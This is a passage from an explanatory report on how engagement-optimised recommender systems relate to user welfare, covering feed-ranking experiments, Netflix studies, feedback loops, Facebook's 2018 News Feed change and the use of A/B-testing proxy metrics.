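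The platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic material for these users as before. A company that judged the change by time spent or advertising would have rejected it. To learn whether users were better off, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment in which they showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity. People who saw the more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want to read similar posts later, since people who dislike the posts should ask for more.

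Only some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. People can pay attention to something without wanting more of it, but some online quarrels are apparently just entertaining. The survey shows that people can click on posts that make them worse off, but it doesn't establish that they were better off spending 9 per cent less time on Facebook.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower set of posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. The experiment ran in summer 2024 with 1,256 Americans, all Democrats or Republicans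 who already saw some political content. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension reranked some people's feeds for a week.

One experiment moved these posts far down participants' feeds, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. Those participants ended 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. A parallel experiment added about eleven such posts a day to other people's feeds, and they ended 2.5 degrees colder. At the rate hostility between the American parties has been growing, each shift is as large as three years of change or slightly more.

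Participants rated their emotions on a similar scale in short surveys inside the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad while using X, and anger and sadness rose by about the same amounts among those who saw more. These differences were no longer detectable by the day after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect of the extension on their experience, so few people can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

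Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and conclude that any effect is probably small. That may be too optimistic. With hostile posts out of the way, people liked 4.15 per cent of posts instead of 4.96 per cent, a fall of about 16 per cent, and reposted 0.46 per cent instead of 0.74 per cent, a fall of about 38 per cent. These falls could be due to chance, but a platform would want a bigger experiment before treating them as zero. So the result doesn't really contradict the loss of time in the toxicity experiment, which hid many more kinds of rudeness and had its largest effect on Facebook.

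### Where personalisation helps

Netflix users don't follow accounts, so Netflix has no chronological feed to go back to. Without personalisation, its home page would have to show everyone the same titles or pick them at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimated what would happen in these cases, using the viewing histories of two million American users and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix.

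The researchers' model predicts which Netflix title, if any, a user will watch on a given day. It gives each title a value based on what the user has watched before, and adds a bonus if the title is recommended. The researchers could estimate the value and the bonus separately because Netflix doesn't always recommend the same titles to people with similar histories. They then replaced the recommender in the model with simpler ones.

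| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
| --- | --- |
| An older personalised method that Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

These are simulations, but the researchers checked the model against a real experiment in which Netflix showed some users more or fewer titles of certain kinds. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched.

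Recommendations could increase viewing just by putting titles in front of people. Zielnicki and colleagues compared how likely people are to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51 per cent of the difference to the first group being more likely to watch the title anyway, and 7 per cent to the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody. The remaining 42 per cent arises because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix selects.

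Suppose an average user has a 0.1 per cent chance of watching a certain film today. In the model, recommending the film to that user triples the chance to 0.3 per cent, which is the average effect. The users who actually get the recommendation have a chance of about 3 per cent. Roughly 1.5 percentage points of that come from their existing taste, and about 1.2 from the recommendation having a larger effect on them than on the average user. Titles of middling popularity benefit most, because users find the hits without recommendations and very obscure titles suit too few people.

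These results all measure engagement, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to say how much users gain. A recommendation may save someone twenty minutes of searching, tell them about a film they will love, or merely get them to watch something when they would otherwise have gone to bed. In the model, all three appear as the same bonus. The researchers do argue that engagement and variety are good proxies for value to the company, because both go along with long-term satisfaction and with people keeping their subscriptions.

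The gain is easier to measure in shopping, because buyers pay. Zielnicki and colleagues cite a study by Donnelly and colleagues (2024) at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, among the evidence that personalised recommendations increase consumption compared with non-personalised ones. Donnelly and colleagues also used a randomised experiment and a model of how people search to estimate consumer surplus, and concluded that it rose substantially even though the shop's ranking gave some weight to profit.

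A count of purchases alone couldn't have established that. Suppose a shopper would buy a $500 sofa that is worth $600 to her, for a surplus of $100. A personalised list might show her another $500 sofa that is worth $700 to her, which would double her surplus. Or it might put a $650 sofa that is worth $700 to her at the top, where she sees it first and stops looking. She still buys one sofa and the shop takes more money, but her surplus falls to $50.

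### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things over very different periods, and few of them measured welfare directly.

| Study | Period | Engagement measure | Closest measure of welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milli and colleagues | One sitting | None | Wish to see similar tweets |
| Guess and colleagues | Three months | Time and activity | Political knowledge |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | Reported use | Life satisfaction |
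| Toxicity experiment, in ProMarket | Six weeks | Time, clicks and posts | Payment wanted to read similar posts, in a separate survey |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week | Visits, time, likes and reposts | Anger and sadness |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Simulated | Titles watched | None |

Some findings seem to conflict only because they measure effects over different timescales. A feed can make people angrier while they read it, as it did in the audit and the reranking experiment, without changing how satisfied they are with their lives seven weeks later. Participants in the reranking experiment had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. A five-point difference in anger during those minutes is a real harm, but it could easily fail to show up in answers to a question about life in general.

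Every experiment also changed the feeds of only a small number of people and left the rest of the platform the same. A creator with 100,000 followers won't write differently because a few hundred of them are in a study, but she probably would if the whole platform changed its ranking. Milli and colleagues expect creators to produce more of what engagement ranking rewards once they learn what that is, so experiments like theirs may understate the ranking's effects. Mosseri expects that giving everyone a chronological feed would set off a race to post more often. Both could be right, and experiments on individual users can't measure the combined effect.

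The evidence that engagement diverges from user welfare is strongest for political posts, probably because anger prompts people to reply. Ranking isn't the only cause. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examined more than ten million posts with links to news on seven platforms. The same person's links to the least reliable sites got about 7 per cent more likes and reposts than their links to the most reliable ones, even on Mastodon, which doesn't rank by engagement. People evidently have some appetite for unreliable news sources without an algorithm's help, and a feed that maximises engagement will tend to serve that appetite unless the company penalises those sources, as Meta did.

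With entertainment, what people click is probably closer to what they want. In the Twitter audit, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall but the political ones lower, which suggests that ranking worked reasonably well for non-political tweets. Choosing a film also takes more thought than glancing at a post, though people may start the next episode of a series without thinking. The gap is smaller still for purchases such as sofas, which few people buy often or on impulse.

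The Netflix and Wayfair studies test whether predicting each person's taste helps, and it seems to, while the social media experiments mostly measure what happens when a platform uses such predictions to maximise engagement.

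## Feedback loops between recommendations, behaviour and training data

The experiments in the previous section lasted three months at most. Over a longer period, a recommender also creates *feedback loops*, in which its outputs change the behaviour and data from which it later learns. In the *data loop*, a recommender learns from clicks that its own recommendations caused. In the *preference loop*, repeated exposure changes what people like. In the *producer loop*, creators make more of whatever the ranking rewards. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats users, recommender and creators as a single system in which each affects the others.

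Any of these loops can raise engagement without making anyone better off. A cookery video may collect more clicks than an equally good rival because the platform happened to show it first. A viewer who sees little but cookery for months may lose interest in other subjects and click more predictably. If a cook puts cream in a carbonara so that Italians will complain in the comments, the video rises in a feed that rewards comments.

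### Popularity without quality

Suppose two equally good videos start with one click each. Each new user sees one of them, chosen at random in proportion to past clicks, and clicks it. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

If the first user clicks video A, A leads by two clicks to one, and the next user sees A with probability 2/3. The chance that A collects both of the first two users' clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B collects both is also 1/3, as is the chance of a tie. For any number of users, every possible split is equally likely, so A's long-run share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. In one case out of five, one of the videos ends up with more than 90 per cent of the clicks, though it is no better than the other.

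Popularity doesn't indicate quality here because people click whatever they see. Suppose instead that users always click A when they see it but click B only 80 per cent of the time. A will eventually win, but if B has an early lead of 1,000 clicks to 100, A needs roughly 10 million clicks to catch up.

A platform can avoid most of this by dividing each video's clicks by the number of times it showed that video, which would reveal the difference after a few hundred showings. Recommenders that predict the probability of a click, as X's does, work more like this correction than like the urn. But the correction is incomplete, because people click more on whatever is at the top of the page, and a video that nobody has seen has no click rate.

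*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a richer version of the data loop. A hundred users with fixed tastes each choose one item at every step, based on what they know of their own preferences and how high the item ranks. The paper compares four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that knows exactly how much each user would gain from each item. It measures how alike users have become by pairing similar users and dividing the number of items both have chosen by the number either has chosen.

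Recommenders trained only once made users slightly more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the effect soon faded. Recommenders retrained at every step on behaviour they had already influenced made users steadily more alike, with no matching gain in utility. Users who fell furthest short of their ideal utility also tended to have converged most in behaviour. Since every user chooses exactly one item per step, total engagement never changes, so a company tracking it would not have detected these effects.

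The loop also distorts tests on old data. Chaney and colleagues point out that testing a new recommender on past clicks tends to favour one that resembles the system that produced those clicks. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data to correct for this raised utility and made users' behaviour less alike. The simulated recommenders were much simpler than today's, so the results are better evidence that the loop can do harm than of how much it does now.

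### Forecasts that come true

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. Recommendations often rely on such predictions. A platform that expects people to watch a video will show it prominently, so more people watch it.

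A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it would itself produce. A stable model is not always optimal. Suppose a biased coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time without a forecast, and that a forecast shifts the true chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because it raises the true chance to exactly 75 per cent. The optimal forecast is about 83 per cent. It raises the true chance only to about 77 per cent, so it is wrong, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the coin has become more predictable.

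A recommender that minimises its prediction error can reduce that error by making its users more predictable. The error can also fall if the users it predicts badly leave, as *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) notes. If its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time for half its users and 60 per cent for the rest, its average accuracy is 75 per cent. If the second group leaves, the average rises to 90 per cent.

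Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if small changes to the model change the data little enough, and if the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved. Otherwise retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that when predictions strongly influence the data, a single stable model may not exist.

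Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. In one example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on the video and partly on the platform's forecast, because a higher forecast earns it a more prominent place:

watch time = own appeal + β × forecast

If a tutorial has an own appeal of 4 minutes and β is 0.5, a forecast of 4 minutes leads to 6 minutes of viewing. The platform retrains and forecasts 6 minutes, which leads to 7. The next round leads to 7.5, and later rounds approach the stable forecast of 8 minutes, which is own appeal divided by (1 − β). The forecast approaches this value from any starting point. The platform can also calculate β from two rounds of retraining. Here the forecast rose by 2 minutes and then by 1, so β is 1/2.

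If β is 1 or more, the forecasts grow without limit. Engineers can prevent this by adding a penalty of strength δ for large forecasts. The stable forecast for a video is then its own appeal divided by (1 + δ − β). Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes retraining converge, however strong the feedback is. If promotion affects every video equally, the stable forecasts rank the videos by their own appeal.

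The ranking can still be wrong if promotion helps some videos more than others. For example, a prank video might have less appeal of its own than another video but benefit more from a prominent position.

| | Own appeal | β | Stable forecast, no penalty | Stable forecast, δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutorial | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Prank video | 3 | 0.7 | 10 | 2.3 |

Without a penalty the prank video ranks first. The penalty weakens the loop enough to put the tutorial back on top.

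The calculation assumes plenty of data on every video, so it leaves out the early luck that matters so much in the urn model. Own appeal, the time people would spend on a video without the platform's influence, is also still a form of engagement, and a video that leaves people wanting more could have a lot of it.

### Hits and lesser-known titles on Netflix

If recommenders behave like the urn, they might increasingly concentrate viewing on a few hits. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked for Netflix, tested how improving a recommender affects this concentration. The experiment covered 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others received each improvement as Netflix released it.

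The improvements shifted some share of viewing from the most popular 5 per cent of titles, mainly to moderately popular ones, while the share of the least popular half of the catalogue barely changed. The sum of the squares of each title's share, a standard index of concentration, fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. Total viewing time rose by 0.37 per cent.

Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender recommends hits by default when it has too little data to tell who would like a less popular title. A better model can find that title's audience from fewer plays, but very obscure titles still generate too little data for this to work. The explanation fits the urn, where popularity misleads because the system has no other evidence.

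Subscribers with the improved recommender watched 1.3 per cent more titles to the end or for at least half an hour, and gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings. But they were slightly less likely to get that far with each title they started, or to rate it positively. They may have tried a few titles that they would otherwise have skipped. So they probably found more titles they liked, but the average match was no better.

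The result contradicts the idea that better recommenders always concentrate attention. It doesn't rule out a data loop at Netflix, because both groups used a mature system that had learned from years of recommended viewing. Platforms that display popularity may get a different result. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Salganik and colleagues in which telling people what was popular could increase concentration on hits.

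### Recommendations that change tastes

The models described so far assume that people's tastes stay the same. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises after each click and falls whenever the user sees the item without clicking. The paper calls interests *degenerate* if they drift without limit from where they started. Under mild conditions, this happens with any item that the platform keeps showing forever, even if it picks items at random, and the recommender then affects only how fast the user's interests drift.

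In this simulation, users' interests drifted fastest when the recommender picked the items whose appeal grew most with each click, which also maximised clicks in the long run. Drift was slower with a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly, and slower still with ones that had to learn them from clicks. Better prediction therefore narrows a person's interests faster in this model, whereas at Netflix it spread viewing out. Both findings can be true because a platform's total viewing can become more varied while each viewer's becomes less so.

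Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items continually, so that the system doesn't have to keep showing the same ones. This may help less when the interest is in a whole category, because a platform can add a thousand football clips a day and still show someone only football. The model also leaves out boredom, which stops many interests from growing for ever. And a strong interest isn't necessarily bad. Someone who takes up chess because of a recommendation will click on more chess videos and may be very glad to have found them.

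Judging whether a change in taste is good or bad requires choosing which tastes to judge it by. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try several in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy with the available content, and who choose more predictably when they have certain tastes. One recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised long-run engagement. A third also optimised over the long run, but its objective gave equal weight to engagement and to how well the content suited two other sets of preferences: those the user started with and those the user would have developed from random recommendations.

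| Value of what users chose, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run engagement with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender raised engagement by 31 per cent, a success by that metric, but it made users' choices worthless by the standards they started with. The recommender with safeguards produced less engagement but did much better by both other standards.

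The researchers designed the simulation to reward changing people's tastes, so we can infer little about real platforms from the size of the effect. Initial preferences are also a poor standard on their own, because by that standard the new chess player's enthusiasm would count as a loss. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and use several standards because none is reliable alone. A platform would also have to estimate people's preferences from their clicks. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, methods that train a recommender on long-run rewards are still largely experimental, which may limit the danger for now. But in the simulation, even the recommender that considered only immediate engagement shifted tastes, though by less.

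### The rabbit hole on YouTube

The best-known claim about a preference loop is that YouTube leads people down a *rabbit hole*, from ordinary political videos to increasingly extreme ones. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued this in 2018. A milder idea is that a platform creates a *filter bubble*, mostly showing people views like their own but not increasingly extreme ones.

Early tests could not separate the algorithm's influence from people's own choices. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, notes that most studies ignored personalisation. Many followed random chains of recommendations from a starting video, which is not how people watch YouTube. Other researchers found that people who commented on moderately radical channels often later commented on more radical ones, but they might have done so without the algorithm's influence.

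*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two later studies by Hosseinmardi and colleagues. The first tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample of people. Viewers often reached political videos from links on other websites, and those who watched radical videos tended to have similar interests elsewhere online. In the second, the researchers gave automated accounts the histories of real users and then switched those accounts to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extremist history, which is evidence against the idea that the algorithm traps people.

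Audits with automated accounts don't all agree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) includes some that found filter bubbles on YouTube. Liu and colleagues cite an audit with 100,000 accounts, which concluded that the algorithm directed right-wing users towards extreme content, though extremity increased only slightly along a chain of recommendations. These audits also can't measure whether a video changes anyone's mind.

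Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations taken from YouTube's own network. A randomly chosen group got three recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other side. The rest got two from each side. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

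The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But political attitudes hardly changed. The few significant effects on policy views were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons showed no effect. For people with moderate views, whether the first video was liberal or conservative made more difference than the recommendations did.

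Slanted recommendations didn't reliably increase engagement, either. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier when they were slanted.

Liu and colleagues found that YouTube's own recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and that extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones. Their fourth experiment therefore tested an artificial rabbit hole by assigning people a series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. This also had little effect on attitudes.

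This evidence contradicts the claim that YouTube's algorithm radicalises people on a large scale. It doesn't rule out that an earlier version did more harm, since YouTube changed the algorithm in 2019. And 23 minutes of videos on two familiar issues can't show what years of viewing do to a small number of susceptible people.

### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling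 through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook scored interactions on an internal scale and ranked posts to produce as many points as possible.

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before choosing this proxy, Facebook had asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful, KEYT reports. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction.

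That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post, about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all 16,000 counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes before the multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

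Political parties told Facebook something similar. One party in Poland estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. BuzzFeed and the parties had reasons to blame Facebook, and BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But the parties were also admitting to behaviour that made them look bad, which makes their accounts more believable.

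Facebook's own researchers reached much the same conclusion. They found that misinformation and toxic content were especially common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. The ranking score measured how much people interacted, but not whether they were being friendly. By the company's measures, the change partly worked. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had become worse.

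Staff then proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for health and civic information in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. A memo from that April records that Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but would not launch it if it significantly reduced the proxy, meaningful social interactions. Facebook did change some of the weights, and by September 2020 an emoji reaction earned at most two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

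Responding to the investigation, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", many of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a team at Facebook worked to limit this. Stone's point is fair, but the claim in the documents was narrower: that the change had made Facebook an angrier place.

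*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) looked for effects on politics outside Facebook. In its model, people with extreme views are more likely to like and share what they read. Giving likes and shares more weight therefore raises engagement but promotes extreme and inaccurate news. If moderates share as readily as everyone else, as may be true of entertainment, the same change raises both engagement and the accuracy of the news that people read.

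They then compared Italians who used the internet to form political opinions with those who did not, before and after the change. The share of internet users who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the others, from an overall average of 36 per cent. Germano and colleagues suggest that Guess and colleagues' experiment found no such effect partly because it changed only a few people's feeds.

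That is a good reason to study changes that reach everyone at once, but this study can't isolate the effect of Facebook's change. The survey question covered the internet in general, and anyone who chose "left" over "centre-left" counted as outside the centre. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the effect became clear only from the third month after Facebook's change. The election campaign could have pushed people who follow politics online away from the centre even if Facebook had not changed its feed.

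## How A/B testing turns a proxy into product decisions

Large platforms make many product decisions using rules like Zuckerberg's condition that the reshare change must not significantly reduce Facebook's proxy. They A/B test a change, compare a few metrics, and launch it if the metrics look good enough. The choice of metric therefore affects the whole product, including notifications, layouts and default settings that don't involve a ranking score.

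### From an idea to a launch

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes how large technology companies usually test and launch features. A team builds a new feature and tries it on a small share of traffic for a week or two. If the metrics look promising, the team takes the results to a launch review to decide whether everyone gets the feature.

Suppose a team at a video platform thinks that larger thumbnails would help people find something to watch. It picks 40,000 users at random to get the new thumbnails and another 40,000 to keep the old ones. Because the assignment is random, any other difference between the groups is due to chance. The team's main metric is the share of users who click on a video. It also tracks a *guardrail metric*, which the change must not make noticeably worse. Here the guardrail is retention, the share of users who come back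 the following week.

| | Old thumbnails | New thumbnails | Difference in points | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked on a video | 50.0% | 51.0% | +1.0 | 0.35 |
| Came back the next week | 50.0% | 49.9% | −0.1 | 0.35 |

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A change with no effect produces such a result 5 per cent of the time. The rise in clicks is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the fall in retention is 0.3. A common launch rule requires a significant gain on the main metric and no significant loss on a guardrail, so the new thumbnails launch.

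The fall in retention may well be due to chance. If it is real, the platform has lost one user in a thousand and will probably never know why. A test of this size would miss even a true fall of half a percentage point about 70% of the time, so the guardrail offers little protection.

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, recommend checking the whole testing system with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same product. About 5 per cent of these tests should still show a significant difference. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) includes an outside admirer's remark that Microsoft's search engine was running 200 experiments at once. If all 200 changes were useless, about five would look significantly better by chance.

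### How many users a test needs

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of users required in each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric across users, and δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. The 16 is approximately 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent threshold and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. For a yes-or-no metric with a rate of 50 per cent, the variance is 0.25.

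To detect a 1-percentage-point change in a 50 per cent click rate, a company needs 16 × 0.25/0.01² = 40,000 users per group. To detect a 0.1-percentage-point change in a 50 per cent retention rate, it needs 4 million, because an effect ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many users. If each user could be in only one test at a time, a platform with 100 million users could run 1,250 of the click tests at once but only 12 of the retention tests.

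A subscription business usually cares more about retention than about clicks, but most product changes barely affect retention. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) compares clicks with plays, the outcome that a series of tests at Netflix was meant to improve. About 60 per cent of the versions tested had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25 per cent had one on plays. Relative to noise, the effects on clicks were about six times as large. As a rule of thumb, the number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio of effect to noise, so a test of clicks needs roughly a thirty-sixth as many users as a test of plays.

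A team can therefore get clear results every two weeks if it judges its work by clicks, but mostly inconclusive ones if it judges its work by retention. This helps explain why companies come to rely on sensitive proxies, even when everyone involved knows they are proxies.

Combining metrics can also reduce the number of users a test needs. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) describes how ShareChat, an Indian social media company, counted a test as a success if daily users, users who engaged, or time spent changed significantly. Checking three metrics raises the chance of a false positive, so the company used a stricter threshold for each. It still needed 3.5 times fewer users than with daily users alone. The researchers had checked that none of the three had ever significantly contradicted the company's *north star metric*, the long-run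 outcome it says it wants to improve, such as growth or revenue. That check doesn't show that any of the three agrees with user welfare.

### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

During one test at Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Bing's executives judged its progress largely by its share of all web searches and by revenue, so a launch rule based on those goals would have kept the bug.

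Kohavi and colleagues explain that people searched again because their first search had failed, and clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now more useful than the results beside them. To find a better metric, they split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

The design of a test fixes the number of users. Searches per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean people can't find what they want and a fall may mean they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its launch metric, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. It would try to reduce searches per session only if people still completed their tasks.

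For example, someone who has 10 sessions a month and searches twice in each makes 20 searches. If the bug raises searches per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If the user then gets frustrated and cuts back to 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6. A two-week test would probably end before that happened, though sessions per user might already have started to fall.

Sessions per user suits a search engine, where people want to get an answer and leave, but it suits a feed less well because someone may open a feed twenty times a day out of habit.

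### Adverts that people learn to ignore

Google faced a slower version of the same problem. Showing more adverts beside search results raises revenue at once, but if the extra adverts are poor, people gradually learn to ignore all adverts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this "ads blindness".

Running an ordinary test for several months wasn't enough to measure the effect of learning, because the direct effect of showing different adverts also changes with the seasons and with other system updates, and these changes can be larger than the effect of learning. The researchers therefore gave one group the new version for about three months, then showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned.

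To get results before the three months were over, the researchers also showed the new version each day to a new random group of users who had until then seen the old one. They compared each group with people who had been seeing the new version all along. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, people's willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the adverts they had seen, then levelled off.

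Suppose extra adverts bring 10 per cent more clicks in the first week, but after three months people are 15 per cent less willing to click. Total clicks are then 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times the original number, a fall of 6.5 per cent. Because of effects like this, Google cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business.

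Users benefited because Google loses money when they ignore adverts. A longer test won't always favour users. The phone experiment showed that social apps can be habit-forming, and a habit-forming feature might look even better after three months than after two weeks.

### Predicting the long run

Few companies can wait three months for every decision, so they look for a *surrogate*, a short-run metric that predicts an effect on a long-run outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers have used counts of one type of white blood cell as a surrogate for deaths from AIDS. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received gives you no further information about the outcome. In effect, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

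Watch time can easily fail this condition. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a company can lengthen sessions equally by showing more interesting videos or ones that are harder to stop watching, but only the more interesting videos make users better off. If welfare affects whether people keep their subscriptions, the company can't predict retention from session length without knowing which change it made.

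*The surrogate index* (2025), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, combines several short-run metrics that together may capture a change's whole effect on a long-run outcome. The company first uses old data to fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from these metrics. It then applies the formula to everyone in the test and compares the average prediction for each of the two groups. Suppose each extra active day in a month predicts 2 points more retention, and each extra film finished predicts 1 point more. A change that adds 0.1 active days and 0.2 films per user is then predicted to raise retention by 0.4 points.

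Athey and colleagues tried this on a Californian job training programme, and found that a year and a half of employment data would have been enough to estimate its effect over nine years. The method requires the metrics together to meet Prentice's condition, and to predict the outcome in the test as well as they did in the old data. New features can break the second requirement. For example, extra notifications can make a visit weaker evidence of enjoyment.

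Companies with hundreds of past tests can instead check how closely each proxy has tracked the long-run metric. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-run metric:

quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise ratio)

The noise ratio is the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects. It shrinks as tests get larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. In this hypothetical comparison, the larger test has 20 times as many users.

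| Proxy | Correlation of true effects | Noise ratio, small test | Quality, small test | Quality, large test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return visits | 0.8 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Clicks | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Using 307 past tests of a recommender, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that their best combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.30. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a change moves the proxy and the long-run metric in the same direction about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Many of the mismatches presumably involve tiny effects, so the proxy is more useful than this suggests, but the result is still modest for a metric meant to track the company's own goal.

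Zito and colleagues examined 70 metrics in more than 300 tests at Google and found that the more often a metric showed a significant effect, the less closely it tracked long-run daily active users, the north star metric in these tests. They therefore looked for *Pareto optimal* combinations of metrics, meaning that no other combination does better on one of these two criteria without doing worse on the other.

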